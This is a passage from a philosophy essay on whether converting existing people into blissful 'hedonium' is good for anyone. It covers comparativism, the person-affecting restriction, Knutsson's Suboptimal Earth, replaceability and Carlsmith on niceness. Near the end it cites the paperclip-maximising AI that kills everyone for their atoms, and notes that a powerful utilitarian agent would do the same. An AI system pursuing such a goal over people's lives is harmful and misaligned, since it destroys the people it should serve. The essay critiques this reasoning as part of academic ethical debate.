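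We normally expect such judgements to hold whichever outcome comes about. If emigrating would be worse for Anna than staying, it will still be worse for her once she has emigrated. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz explain this expectation as a habit we form by comparing outcomes in which the same person exists. Since they can explain why Accessibility fails here, they are not rejecting it just to save their view.

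They still need to say what makes living better for Beth if she has no level of well-being in the other outcome. They suggest imagining a guardian angel who cares only about her. The angel would prefer that Beth have a life with well-being of 80 rather than never exist, but that she never exist rather than have a life with well-being of −20. More formally, one outcome is better for a person than another if and only if we ought to prefer it for her sake. They admit this may be circular, because preferring something "for her sake" may just mean preferring it because it is better for her.

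Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve raise a different objection. Suppose a couple could conceive a child whose life would be dreadful, and they decide not to for the child's sake. While they are deciding, the guardian angel would prefer that the child never exist, so never existing is better for the child. Once it is too late to conceive, the child will never exist, and Arrhenius and Rabinowicz have to say that never existing is not better for anyone. It is odd for a decision to stop being good for someone just because the couple has carried it out. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz could deny that the angel's earlier preference was a judgement about what was better for the child, but then the angel's preferences would no longer explain what "better for" means.

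This is a real weakness, but the view also fits some ordinary attitudes unusually well. People are often glad to have been born, and few grieve for the other children their parents might have had.

Some philosophers defend the comparison in other ways. Johansson (2010), in *Being and Betterness*, rejects Roberts's and Holtug's defences but concludes for different reasons that existing can be better or worse for a person. Piller (2023), in *Glad to be alive*, argues that something that meets a standard meets it better than something that fails to, even if the failure is conceptual. Anna is arguably a better pianist than a teapot, although it would be wrong to call the teapot a bad pianist. Similarly, if Beth existed, she could say that her life is better for her than never existing, which does her no good. That seems fair, but it is very different from saying that she would have lost something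 by never existing.

### Speaking of people who never exist

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think that never existing can be worse for Beth even if the wave comes. They deny that a person is always just a concrete object when we talk about what might have happened to her. We can sensibly discuss whether Pope Francis would have been happier if he had married. They think we can just as sensibly discuss the son Nelson and Emma Hamilton might have had if Nelson had survived Trafalgar, provided we describe the boy precisely enough to pick him out. On their view, if the boy would have had a great life, it is worse for him that he was not born.

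They agree that such people have no level of well-being, not even zero. They need only a level at which *existing* would be neither better nor worse for a person than never existing. Existing at any higher level is better for her, and the 80 in Beth's row is presumably higher.

Greaves and Cusbert (2021), in *Comparing existence and non-existence*, argue that the metaphysical argument against comparativism would also rule out ordinary comparisons between two lives. Suppose that living to 80 is better for Anna than living to 60. In a possible world where Anna was never born, there is no Anna for whom living to 80 is better. If a comparison between two lives can't be true in one world and false in another, then living to 80 is not better for Anna in our world either. The same would be true of everybody, since anyone might not have been born.

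An opponent of comparativism can reply that Accessibility claims less than this. It applies only to what would be true if one of the two outcomes being compared came about, and Anna exists in both of the outcomes compared in her case. But we can then reasonably ask why a comparison must remain true in those outcomes but need not in others.

Greaves and Cusbert suggest that comparisons of this kind are between possible lives, meaning ways things might go for a given person. This removes the need for Beth herself to be present. Their suggestion doesn't settle whether never existing counts as one of those lives or, if it does, where it ranks. Pummer, in *The Worseness of Nonexistence*, describes a version in which "Lucy" refers to a "null life" in the world where Lucy never exists, and that null life is worse than the good life she might have had.

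Ingmar Persson goes further in *Inclusive Ethics* (2017). He believes that, in one sense, there *are* merely possible beings, who never come to exist in the ordinary way. On his view, nothing is good or bad for them, and this is worse for them than a good life would be. Bykvist and Campbell reply that Persson treats having no value as if it were having neutral value. It is neither good nor bad for Beth that 2 + 2 = 4, but this doesn't make it worse for her than something good, or better for her than something bad.

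Bykvist and Campbell also ask how a merely possible being is related to an actual person such as Tommy, a child who lives in constant pain. Persson thinks that if Tommy had never existed, there would still have been a merely possible being for whom things were neutral. But that being would have no body or location. If it is Tommy, something without a body could have been a flesh-and-blood child, which seems impossible. If it isn't Tommy, its neutral condition doesn't show that never existing would have been better for Tommy.

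Persson compares never existing to being an infant born without the parts of the brain needed for consciousness. He argues that nothing is good or bad for that infant, but that a conscious, happy life would have been better for it. Bykvist and Campbell point out that the infant, unlike someone never born, exists and is a living animal. If people are essentially beings with a capacity for consciousness, a working brain might not benefit the infant, because it would bring someone new into existence.

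Persson is partly motivated by a worry that absolute benefits can't give us reasons to create anyone. If we don't create Beth, there is nobody we have failed to benefit, so the reason to create her seems to disappear when we don't act on it. Bykvist and Campbell answer that the reason can come from what our action *would* do. If letting Anna live would lead to someone's existing with a good life, that is a reason to let her live, whether or not we do. This reason to want Beth to be born doesn't require comparing her life with never existing, and it also applies to the new mind.

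### A life that lasts one second

Pummer defends comparativism by comparing a very early death with a life that just fails to start. He assumes that being a person depends on having some property, perhaps certain psychological capacities, to a sufficient degree, and that nothing else, such as a soul, appears at the threshold.

In one of his scenarios, something is just above the threshold for a single second before it is destroyed. If it had survived, it would have lived 80 good years as Lucy. Lucy has died, and her death deprived her of those years. In the other scenario, the thing is just below the threshold when it is destroyed. If it had survived, it would have become Lucy and lived the same 80 years. An opponent of comparativism has to say that this destruction is no worse for Lucy, because she never existed.

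The two scenarios hardly differ, yet in one someone loses 80 good years and in the other nobody loses anything. If the good life would have lasted 1,080 years, the difference in value would be even larger, though the facts would differ just as little. Pummer finds this implausible and concludes that never existing must be worse for Lucy too. He adds that making the threshold vague doesn't help much, because it would then be vague whether the scenarios differed enormously, which seems almost as bad.

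This is a good argument against a sudden jump in value at the threshold, but it is much less clear that it helps Beth. We could remove the jump by letting the loss shrink gradually as the thing has less of the relevant property. Pummer notes that this would leave some loss just below the threshold, so it doesn't help his opponents. But an egg and a sperm that never meet are far below the threshold, and their loss might have shrunk to nothing.

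We could also deny that Lucy loses very much when she dies after one second. Pummer assumes that a death can get worse without limit as the good life it takes away gets longer. Many people who think death is bad because it deprives us of something would still doubt that it is worse for a newly formed embryo than for a young woman with friends and plans.

### Only bad lives compare

Nebel (2019) starts from this doubt in *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*. He imagines an asteroid that may kill everyone tomorrow. Addie is twenty and Ziggy is a zygote, and both will otherwise live happily to eighty. Many people think the asteroid would be worse for Addie, even though Ziggy would lose twenty more years than she would. But suppose both would instead live in unrelieved misery until eighty. Then the asteroid seems better for Ziggy than for Addie, because it spares him more suffering.

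Nebel extends this pattern to people who never exist. On his view, which he calls asymmetric comparativism, a bad life is worse for a person than never existing, but a good life is incommensurable with never existing, meaning that it is neither better, worse, nor equally good for the person.

He explains this with conditional desires, such as someone's desire to scratch their nose *if it itches*. The desire is satisfied if their nose itches and they scratch it, frustrated if it itches and they can't, and cancelled if it doesn't itch. It makes sense for them to prefer satisfaction or cancellation to frustration, but they have no particular reason to want an itch so that they can scratch it.

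Nebel suggests that things are good for a person only on conditions that require her to exist. A good life meets those conditions and provides the goods, while a terrible life meets them but fails to provide the goods. If she never exists, the conditions are not met, so she is not deprived of anything. On this view, Beth would be better off never existing if her life would be at −20, but she would not be worse off never existing if it would be at 80.

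Some hedonists will reply that pleasure is simply good, unlike scratching an itch. Nebel thinks they could still accept that pleasure is good for a thing only if that thing is or has been conscious. This would explain why we don't pity rocks for having no fun. Emma believes that the ground will be happy, but if Nebel is right, making soil conscious and blissful does not benefit the soil, and the resulting mind is not better off than if nobody had made it.

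His view also avoids Pummer's jump. A Lucy who dies after a second of life loses very little if her life would have been good, and is spared a great deal if it would have been terrible. If she never exists, she loses nothing in the good case and is spared just as much in the bad one.

One might worry that Nebel makes it wrong to have children. Even a happy life contains some frustration, so it would seem to be worse than never existing in one way and better in none. Nebel replies that we can't infer from this that it is worse overall. His reason is easier to see with three people whose lives would all be good:

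| | Clara | David | Ellen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Future 1** | 50 | 60 | never exists |
| **Future 2** | 60 | never exists | 50 |
| **Future 3** | never exists | 50 | 60 |

Future 2 is better than Future 1 for Clara and, if good lives are incommensurable with never existing, it isn't worse for David or Ellen. On the same assumption, Future 3 is better than Future 2 for Ellen and worse for nobody, and Future 1 is better than Future 3 for David and worse for nobody. If being better for someone and worse for nobody always made a future better, Future 2 would be better than Future 1, Future 3 better than Future 2, and Future 1 better than Future 3, which can't be right.

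### Beth at 80 and at −20

Below is what each view implies about whether conversion is better or worse for Beth, and whether existing is better for the new mind than never existing.

| View | Beth, if her life would be worth 80 | Beth, if her life would be worth −20 | New mind, with 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence never compares with non-existence | neither | neither | good for it, but not better |
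| The never-born count as having zero | worse by 80 | better by 20 | better by 1,000 |
| The comparison needs the person to exist | neither if the wave comes; worse if she lives to compare | neither if the wave comes; better if she lives to compare | better |
| Comparisons hold for the never-born too | worse | better | better |
| Only bad lives compare | neither | better | not better |

If Beth's life would have been good, conversion is not good for her on any of these views. At best, it has no effect on her. It could be good for her if open individualism is true, but only because Beth and the new mind would then be the same subject.

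If Beth's life would have been bad, four of the views imply or allow that never existing is better for her. Someone who rejects all such comparisons can still say that her life would have been bad for her in the absolute sense, and that this was a reason to prevent it. But any benefit to Beth doesn't depend on the bliss, since a wave that turned everything into gravel would spare her just as much suffering.

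Saying that her life would have been bad may also be harder than it looks. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve describe a man whose life is mostly struggle, with few pleasures or achievements. When his neighbour tells him that his life is not worth living, he could reasonably feel insulted. He may have treated people well, pursued worthwhile aims and faced his troubles bravely, and he may value his existence despite his very low well-being. If Beth were like him, −20 might accurately measure her well-being and still be a poor reason to be glad for her sake that she was never born.

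Nobody knows in advance what a child's life will be like. Suppose Beth has a nine in ten chance of a life worth 80 and a one in ten chance of a life worth −20. If never existing counts as zero, being born is worth 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 20 = 70 to her on average, and conversion is a bad gamble for her. On Nebel's view, never existing might turn out better for her and could not turn out worse, and the same is true for almost any child. Nebel denies that this makes never existing the safer bet, because "possibly better and certainly no worse" is not a reliable guide when some of the outcomes are incommensurable.

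### What the person-affecting restriction implies

If existence can never be better or worse for someone than non-existence, conversion is better for nobody, so under the person-affecting restriction it can't be better at all. This holds whether the new mind has 1,000 units or a billion, and whether Beth's life would have been wonderful or dreadful. The restriction also implies, in Parfit's example, that depleting the world's resources is no worse for the distant future. Most philosophers who reject comparativism have reasonably given up the restriction rather than accept these conclusions.

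According to Arrhenius's second clause, an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for no one. This seemed to imply that the world without conversion is better, since Anna gains and nobody loses. But the example of Clara, David and Ellen shows that the clause is unreliable if never existing is neither better nor worse for people. That leaves only the weaker conclusion that conversion is not an improvement.

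If a comparison needs the person to exist, the restriction gives an even stranger result. Conversion can then be better only if the wave comes, because otherwise there will be no new mind for whom it is better. *The Affirmative Answer to the Existential Question and the Person Affecting Restriction* (Arrhenius 2015) uses a similar case, in which we can either give everyone an excellent life or add a large number of people in hell. If we sensibly choose not to add them, they don't exist, so under the restriction we can't say that our choice was better.

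Arrhenius therefore adopts a weaker version suggested by Holtug, which requires only that one outcome *would* be better for someone who would exist if either came about. This removes the oddity, but the restriction then hardly constrains the choice about conversion. Conversion would be better for the new mind, while the alternative would be better for Anna and Beth, so either could be better overall.

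The weaker version of the restriction still matters in other cases. Suppose we could add a stranger with a life worth 5 to Anna's world without affecting anyone else. This would lower average well-being, so it would be a change for the worse under average utilitarianism. It would also be worse under critical-level utilitarianism, which subtracts a fixed amount, say 10, from each person's well-being before adding up. The restriction rules out both conclusions because the change would be worse for nobody.

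Comparativism leads to a conclusion that many people find hard to accept when it is combined with Arrhenius's plausible principle: if one outcome would be better than another for everyone who would exist in either, it is better. Suppose that in the first outcome, ten people have lives worth 100 each. In the second, those ten have lives worth 101, and 990 more people have lives worth 1. The second outcome is better for the original ten and, if comparativism is true, for the other 990, so the principle implies that it is better. In the third, all 1,000 people have lives worth 3. This outcome has a larger total and perfect equality, so it seems better still. Together, these two apparent improvements replace ten splendid lives with a thousand that are barely worth living.

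Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion is that, for any population with excellent lives, there is a better one in which everybody's life is barely worth living. It should worry anyone who hopes comparativism will justify hedonium, because it might favour an enormous number of faintly contented minds over a smaller number of ecstatic ones.

Arrhenius considers avoiding it by denying that a barely good life is better for a person than never existing, perhaps because lives between 0 and 10 are not comparable with non-existence. But if two populations are the same size and have no members in common, one with everyone at 8 is surely better than one with everyone at 4. Under this restriction we could not say so, because the first population would be better for nobody.

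On Nebel's view, whether the restriction rules out conversion depends entirely on how good Beth's life would be. If her life would be worth 80, conversion is better for nobody, so it can't be better. If it would be worth −20, conversion is better for her, so the restriction doesn't rule it out. The new mind's 1,000 units make no difference in either case, which seems very odd if they are the reason for converting anything.

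Instead of asking who gains, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve propose ranking equally large populations by position, comparing the worst-off person in one with the worst-off person in the other, and so on up to the best-off. A population that is ahead at every position is better. This handles the case of the 14-year-old girl, since a child she had later would be at 70 and a different child she had now would be at 40. Derek Shiller's principle that we should provide a better world for future generations also makes most sense if it doesn't matter which people they are.

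But under the same ranking, killing Anna can be an improvement. Suppose again that her life so far has contained 70 units. Without conversion, Anna's lifetime total is 120 and Beth's is 80. With it, Anna's total is 70 and the new mind's is 1,000. Conversion raises the higher total but reduces the lower one, so the principle doesn't rank the two outcomes. If Beth's life would have been worth only 60, however, conversion would raise both the higher and the lower total, and so would be better under the principle, even though Anna would still lose 50 units.

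Some philosophers resist this by appealing to people's claims. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve explain that, on these views, existing people have a claim to better lives but nobody has a claim to be created. Anna could then object to conversion on her own behalf, whatever Beth's life would have been like, and if the wave never came, no new mind would exist to object to its absence.

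## Killing everyone for happier replacements: Knutsson's Suboptimal Earth

Conversion could be bad for Anna, Jonas and Emma and still be right. People sometimes accept that an act is right even though someone loses by it, as when a city forces a homeowner to sell to make room for a hospital. A total utilitarian can defend conversion similarly, on the grounds that it creates far more good than it destroys.

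### Three cases against utilitarianism

In *The world destruction argument* (2019), the philosopher Simon Knutsson describes a case he calls Suboptimal Earth. Someone can kill every human, or every sentient being on Earth, and replace them with new beings, such as genetically modified animals, brains in vats or sentient machines. This would increase the total well-being in the future, though perhaps only slightly. Total utilitarianism, which Knutsson calls "traditional", implies that killing and replacing everyone would be right.

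In Suboptimal Paradise, nobody suffers, but the theory still implies that it would be right to kill everyone because their replacements would have slightly more total well-being. The killing therefore can't be excused there as an escape from a miserable world.

In Traditional Utilitarian Elimination, no one is replaced. The bad in the future will outweigh the good if life continues, so traditional utilitarianism implies that it would be right to end all life painlessly. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought that a utilitarian would need Schopenhauer's pessimism to reach this conclusion, but Knutsson points out that the people now alive could be quite happy. Suppose Anna has 50 good units ahead of her and Beth would have 80, but the farms that feed them would breed hens whose lives add up to −200. The future then totals −70, and the theory implies that it would be right to kill everyone,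 including Anna.

It is hard to know whether the real total is positive or negative. Knutsson reports that an agricultural economist rated the lives of chickens raised for meat at 3 on a scale from −10 to 10, while an animal welfare expert rated them at −8.

### The benevolent world-exploder

Knutsson's main purpose is to defend a different theory, negative utilitarianism, which in his strict sense holds that we should minimise suffering and that nothing else matters. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that, under this theory, a ruler with a weapon that could painlessly destroy the human race would have a duty to use it, since anyone left alive would suffer at some point. The theory would make this "benevolent world-exploder" the saviour of mankind. Three years earlier, Ingemar Hedenius had raised a similar objection, in Swedish, to his own view that no amount of good can make up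 for certain evils.

R. N. Smart found the principle in some remarks by Karl Popper. In *Negative utilitarianism* (1989), his brother J. J. C. Smart thought it uncharitable to read Popper as a negative utilitarian, because Popper had at least two other moral principles.

Philosophers still cite the world-exploder as a reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism. Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarianism has the same problem. Dale Jamieson wrote in 1984 that many philosophers had rejected total utilitarianism partly because it seemed to permit killing everyone painlessly and replacing them with equally happy people. According to Knutsson, academics have barely mentioned this objection since, though they keep repeating the world-exploder argument.

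The two theories often agree about conversion. Suppose Anna's 50 units consist of 60 units of pleasure minus 10 of suffering, and Beth's 80 consist of 100 minus 20. If the new mind feels only bliss, conversion reduces suffering from 30 to 0, so both theories favour it. A negative utilitarian would be equally satisfied if the wave left only lifeless matter, because that would also end all suffering. Now suppose the new mind has 1,040 units of pleasure and 40 of suffering. Its total is still 1,000, so a traditional utilitarian would kill Anna, but a negative utilitarian would let her live, because 40 units of suffering are worse than 30. Knutsson uses cases like this to show that traditional utilitarians are not always more reluctant to kill than negative utilitarians.

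He also thinks their reason for killing is worse. We often accept killing that prevents something bad, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots someone about to murder people. Creating extra happy beings does not seem a serious enough reason. This is plausible, but his examples don't help the world-exploder much. The animal is better off dead, and the would-be murderer is a threat. The world-exploder would also kill Anna, who is neither suffering badly nor threatening anyone.

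Knutsson himself holds the more radical view that there is no positive well-being. If he called an experience pleasant, he would mean only that it had fewer problems than his experiences often do. He reports that his major accomplishments have mostly brought relief. If he is right, hedonium is impossible, because the new mind's score could be 0 at best, and conversion into it would achieve no more than conversion into gravel. He accepts that other people describe their experiences differently, and thinks the disagreement may be about how we choose to label them. But it is hard to believe that Emma feels only relief when she is halfway through a shelf of sweets.

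Even if he is wrong about pleasure, anyone who rejects negative utilitarianism because of the world-exploder still has to explain why Suboptimal Earth is more acceptable. The comparison doesn't show that either theory is true, and a person could reasonably reject both. Knutsson thinks Suboptimal Earth is equally a problem for prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for the worse off. It is even a problem for someone who values beauty and courage as well as happiness, if a courageous person could replace the world with a happier and more beautiful one.

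Some utilitarians would say that our reaction to these cases is unreliable. Torbjörn Tännsjö thinks that a doctor should kill one healthy patient to save five others with her organs, if there would be no bad side effects. Knutsson (2017) discusses his argument in an appendix to an earlier version of the paper. Tännsjö thinks we recoil because evolution made us reluctant to kill at close quarters with physical force, and that physical force has no moral importance. This explanation works less well for the wave, because killing Emma with it still seems wrong even though whoever launched it may be light years away and never touch anyone.

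Perhaps we also fail to grasp how many new minds there would be, or how happy they would be. Knutsson answers that we can restate the cases with small numbers and ordinary levels of happiness. The example of Anna and Beth involves only three individuals, and a new mind with 131 units would be enough.

### Why the new mind's gain does not compensate Anna

The total is 1,000 with conversion and 130 without it, a gain of 870, but no individual is 870 units better off.

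This kind of subtraction makes sense within a single life. If Anna gave up 50 units this year and got 1,000 later, she would be 950 better off. John Rawls objected in 1971 that utilitarians apply this reasoning to a whole society, as though everyone's gains and losses belonged to one person. Utilitarians thus seem to neglect what philosophers call the separateness of persons. The new mind's happiness does not make up for Anna's death, because she gets none of it.

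A homeowner forced to sell to the city gets paid, but the new mind could compensate Anna only by leaving her enough matter to live on. Suppose it could leave Anna and Beth everything they need by giving up 150 units. It would then have 850, Anna would have 50 and Beth 80, for a total of 980. All three would have good lives. But 980 is less than 1,000, so a total utilitarian would still kill Anna for the last 20 units. Bostrom's preserve raises the same issue on a larger scale.

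Utilitarians can fairly reply that everyone accepts some losses without compensation. If an ambulance can reach either five injured people or one, the driver should usually go to the five, and the one who dies gets nothing in return. So the separateness of persons can't rule out every trade-off between people. But the driver leaves one person unsaved to help five others who already need it, while conversion kills Anna for the sake of someone who would otherwise never exist or need anything.

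Critics also accuse utilitarians of treating people as containers for value. The philosopher Tom Regan compared this to caring about what is in a cup but not about the cup. On this view, nothing is lost if someone breaks the cup, as long as another cup holds at least as much.

Richard Yetter Chappell answers this charge in "Value Receptacles" (2015). If someone offers you one of two twenty-pound notes, you won't mind which you get, because either will buy the same things. But if you can save only one of two drowning strangers, you should feel torn even if they would benefit equally. Chappell argues that utilitarians can explain the difference by treating each person's well-being as a separate thing to care about, for that person's sake. One person's good can outweigh another's without replacing it. A utilitarian of this kind would believe that something irreplaceable disappears when Anna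 dies, and could sincerely grieve for her.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks utilitarians can't care about Anna herself. But the totals are still 130 and 1,000, so a utilitarian who grieves for her has as much reason to launch the wave as one who doesn't.

### How utilitarians answered

In 2019 Richard Ngo asked in an online discussion whether utilitarians accept the implication of Suboptimal Earth, and several people did. One said they would rather reject the intuition than the theory. Another argued that judging moral theories by our reactions to particular cases is like judging mathematical proofs by how obvious their conclusions seem. Most people get the Monty Hall problem wrong at first, this respondent argued, but that is no reason to invent a new theory of probability. They also thought that evolution explains many of our moral reactions, and that we should start from more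 basic claims, such as that only experience matters and that personal identity does not.

The comparison with mathematics is less helpful than it looks. People who doubt the answer to the Monty Hall problem can play the game a few hundred times and count their wins, but no similar test can show whether killing Anna is right. The claim that only experience matters is also an intuition, and people who reject it may be no more confused than those who accept it.

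One respondent suggested that utilitarians could avoid replacement by calculating each person's lifetime well-being before combining the results. This works for some exchanges. Leaving Beth aside, suppose Anna has had 70 units so far and someone could replace her remaining 50 with a new mind that has 50. Total utilitarianism implies that the exchange makes no difference, since the total is 120 either way. But if we subtract 10 from each life, as in the earlier example of critical-level utilitarianism, the exchange lowers the total from 110 to 100. It also lowers the average per life from 120 to 60.

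Both theories rule out an even exchange but still favour the wave, because hedonium offers a much larger gain. With Beth and the original new mind back in the example, conversion raises the critical-level total from 180 to 1,050 and the average life from 100 to 535.

Other people gave practical reasons against killing everyone. Shulman, who said he was not a utilitarian, argued that utilitarians should commit in advance never to do such things, because they would gain more from cooperating with people who hold other views than from fighting them. Knutsson had made a similar point in his paper, and had also considered a stranger argument, that an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents elsewhere in the universe will do. On this argument, if you kill everyone on your planet for the sake of your values, you should expect others to do terrible things for theirs.

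These are good reasons for most people in most situations, but they are weakest where conversion is possible. Knutsson asked about a dictator so powerful that nobody else's wishes made any difference. Shulman replied that even a dictator might be living in a simulation built to test him, or might meet aliens who cared how he had behaved. But he conceded that one could rule out these possibilities by stipulation, and that a wholly utilitarian dictator would then commit atrocities. He took this as a reason for everyone else to keep such a person out of power.

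Utilitarians sometimes say instead that a good person would follow ordinary moral rules and never consider killing everyone, because people with such habits usually do more good. Knutsson objects that the killing could still be right according to their theory, even if a person with the best habits would not do it. When so much is at stake, it might also be best for a president or dictator to have different habits.

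Moral uncertainty gives a different reason for restraint. Shulman thought it would be absurdly overconfident to refuse existing people even one galaxy out of billions. Someone who strongly suspects that utilitarianism is true, but gives some weight to rights, could leave them the galaxy as a precaution. But if she multiplies her confidence in each theory by how much is at stake under it, the enormous numbers on the utilitarian side could outweigh everything else. In any case, this is a reason for caution for people who doubt utilitarianism, and it doesn't show that the theory itself has a better implication.

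### Replaceable animals

Philosophers discussed replacing farm animals long before anyone imagined hedonium. Some defenders of meat argued that pigs should be grateful for the demand for bacon, since without it there would be hardly any pigs. Henry Salt, an English campaigner for animals, called this the "logic of the larder". He replied that a pig has to exist before anyone can do it a kindness, so causing it to live doesn't excuse killing it. Comparativists would dispute his premise, but even if being created is a benefit, giving a child a wonderful life doesn't entitle the parents to end it.

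*Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?* (McMahan, 2025) examines a narrower claim that Peter Singer defended in *Practical Ethics* (1979). Singer held that a sentient being without self-awareness is replaceable, meaning that it can be permissible to kill it painlessly if one also creates another being whose life will contain at least as much good as the first would have had left. On his view, persons are not replaceable because they are self-conscious. He later recognised that the same reasoning applies to human foetuses and newborn babies, and this made him notorious.

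At the time, Singer was a preference utilitarian, so he judged acts by how far they satisfied preferences. A being that cannot think of itself as having a future cannot prefer to go on living, so killing it thwarts no such preference. The killing does prevent some future pleasure, but Singer thought it made no difference whose life that pleasure was in. But a person usually has a strong desire to live, and creating somebody else doesn't satisfy it.

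The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked why new preferences could not outweigh old ones, since the new mind might want to live at least as much as Anna does. Singer answered that creating a desire in order to satisfy it achieves nothing. We don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water. He compared a new desire to a debt that satisfying the desire only cancels.

McMahan thinks this proves far too much. If satisfying a desire only cancels a debt, then someone who satisfies 95 of their hundred desires ends up five in debt, and no life is worth starting. Singer's solution was that lives also contain things, such as pleasure, love and knowledge, that are good whether or not anyone wanted them beforehand. These can make it permissible to have a child like Beth, even though some of her desires will certainly go unsatisfied.

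But if those goods can outweigh Beth's frustrated desires, then similar goods in the new mind's life can outweigh Anna's frustrated desire to live. Singer could avoid this conclusion by holding that no amount of pleasure or other goods can outweigh a frustrated desire, but then it would be wrong to have Beth. McMahan seems right that Singer can't consistently let such goods outweigh frustrated desires in Beth's case but not in Anna's.

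Singer also appealed to Parfit's cases about which child to have, where creating a better-off person seems to matter as much as benefiting an existing one. McMahan replies that in those cases the same number of people exist whichever option we choose, which isn't true in cases of replacement. If we could either save a woman of 20, who would then live to 80, or create a new person who would live to 60, both options would add 60 years of good life, but hardly anyone would think we have as strong a reason to create the new person as to save the woman.

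McMahan still thinks Singer's distinction is partly right, but he defends it in another way. On his view, the strength of a being's interest in its future depends on how good that future would be and on how closely its present mind is connected to its later one. A newborn has almost no plans or memories to connect it with the adult it will become, so its interest in living is weak, while Anna's is strong. He also thinks satisfying an existing interest matters more than producing the same good by creating someone.

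This helps Anna, but large numbers are still a problem, as McMahan admits. Suppose her connection to her future is 0.9, so that her interest is worth 50 × 0.9 = 45, and we count interests ten times as heavily as the good of new beings. Her claim is then worth 450, less than the new mind's 1,000. If we count interests thirty times as heavily, her claim rises to 1,350, but two new minds are enough to outweigh it.

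For this reason among others, McMahan rejects utilitarianism altogether. He believes there is a moral constraint against killing people who have done nothing to make themselves liable to be killed, and that we may not override it just because total well-being would be higher. But he doesn't think such constraints are absolute. In extreme conditions it could in principle be permissible to replace a person, and he suggests it may be enough if this never happens in practice.

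Hedonium is the sort of extreme condition he has in mind. If any number of happy new beings could override the constraint, the 10⁴⁵ that Häggström imagined in the Milky Way presumably could. McMahan could reply that creating happy beings never overrides the constraint, though preventing a catastrophe for existing people can. That would protect Anna completely, but he would then have to explain why he thinks we have any moral reason to create happy people.

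### What this means for River

On Singer's original view, much depends on whether Emma's cat, River, thinks of herself as existing over time. She may expect her dinner, but it is doubtful that she thinks about next year, and nobody knows how to find out. If she doesn't think of herself this way, and the wave kills her painlessly and creates something at least as happy, Singer's view implies that killing her does not wrong her.

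Normally Emma's grief would still be a strong reason not to kill River. But the wave will kill Emma too, so she won't be there to miss her cat. Many of the indirect reasons utilitarians give against killing, such as survivors' grief and fear, disappear if everyone dies at once, which here leaves only the ten days of dread.

River fares a little better on McMahan's view. If she has 10 units of good ahead of her and her connection to them is only 0.1, she still has an interest worth 1. He also thinks that moral constraints protect animals less strongly than people. Her claim might be enough to rule out killing her for no reason, but not to rule out the wave.

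The distinction between replaceable and irreplaceable beings also separates some humans from others. Emma is clearly a person, since she has plans for a pink Pokéball and a list of days to cross off. If she had a newborn brother, Singer's view would imply that the wave wronged her but not him. Many people would see this as a reason to reject the distinction. McMahan's version makes the distinction a matter of degree, which seems more believable, but the brother would still have little more protection than the cat.

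Neither view implies that replacement would be *good* for River. It would be bad for her to lose her remaining years, however well another creature did afterwards.

### Property and consent

One reader of Emma's story preferred optimised experience even to a universe full of particular people with wonderful lives, but opposed converting anyone by force on the grounds that it would violate people's property rights. The reader argued that you don't get to decide what happens to other people's things, even if you would use them better.

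The point about property works better as a claim about authority. Anna's life is hers to decide about, and other people need her permission before they use it for their own purposes, however good those are. Describing killing as a kind of theft is a little odd, because Anna loses atoms every day and doesn't care who gets them. If the wave instantly replaced each of her atoms with an identical one, she would have no complaint. She objects to losing them all at once because it would kill her.

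Another reader replied that property rights are only a rule of thumb, which we follow because it usually makes people better off. The reader also argued that people don't freely choose to stay alive, because evolution programmed living things, without their consent, to resist their own destruction and to produce offspring that do the same, even when they suffer terribly. On this view, the only options are forced programming by nature and forced reprogramming by the wave.

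Nobody consents to the desires they start with. Evolution gave us our liking for pleasure as well as our fear of death. If the fear of death doesn't count because we never agreed to it, our liking for bliss shouldn't count either, and the case for hedonium loses much of its appeal. Anna's wish to bring up a daughter can be her own wherever it came from, just as the opinions she expresses in her native language are her own, though she didn't choose the language.

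"Reprogramming" also suggests that somebody will be there afterwards with better desires. But if the wave uses Anna as raw material, it kills her while she still objects to dying.

The same reader compared conversion to putting down a pet that is in pain and can't recover. We do this without the animal's consent, and it can be the kindest thing to do. The comparison fits people and animals whose future holds little except suffering, and there may be many of them, but it doesn't fit Emma. Someone could defend a wave as merciful if it spared everyone with a good life ahead, but the wave in the story doesn't.

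Existing people also have a right to refuse conversion, even if it would not be a bad outcome overall. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would save her life. If Anna can refuse something that would be good for her, she can surely refuse something that would kill her for someone else's benefit. Conversion with everyone's consent would avoid this objection.

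### Carlsmith on being nice

Writers on artificial intelligence often imagine a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which kills everyone because their bodies contain useful atoms. Carlsmith (2024), in *Being nicer than Clippy*, points out that a consistent utilitarian with enough power would do much the same to make hedonium. In theory, he writes, "utilitarianism is omnicidal, too". This would also be true of a utilitarian who preferred something richer than pleasure, because human bodies are very unlikely to be the most efficient arrangement of matter for producing any particular good.

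Carlsmith thinks most people have another value, which he calls niceness. A nice person gives some weight to what others want just because they want it. If you woke up among much weaker aliens with different values, the fact that they didn't want to die would itself be a reason not to kill them. Niceness doesn't require treating every desire as equally good, and he rejects the idea that morality consists only of satisfying preferences, partly because some people are sadists.

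Carlsmith illustrates this with an imaginary group of law-abiding people whose favourite hobby is making paperclips, which fill their garages and gardens. A utilitarian might regret the waste, since the same space could contain much more happiness. But most of us would think that what these people do at home is their own business, as it is with stamp collectors. Carlsmith thinks that liberal societies depend on such boundaries, which let people with different values live together. A utilitarian who measures the goodness of the whole world has no deep reason to respect them.

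We sometimes override these boundaries, for instance to stop parents from abusing their children. Carlsmith observes that such interventions usually prevent someone else from violating a boundary, and he allows that serious suffering can justify them too. These reasons might justify a wave that rescued hens from cages, but not one that killed Emma because her happiness was below the maximum.

Several of Carlsmith's readers doubted that boundaries could matter so much morally. One pointed out that parents constantly make children eat, learn and get vaccinated against their will, and that we distinguish this from abuse by whether it harms the child, not by whether someone crossed a boundary. Another thought that utilitarianism already includes the value of freedom, because people enjoy making their own decisions at home. This is true while those people are alive. But if their enjoyment of freedom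 is just a source of well-being, a larger amount of bliss can outweigh it, so utilitarianism would no longer justify leaving them their gardens once someone invented hedonium.

Carlsmith admits that nobody has worked out exactly where the boundaries lie. It is unclear, for example, whether wild animals have a right to their territory. But Anna's body and the ground Emma is standing on are not borderline cases.

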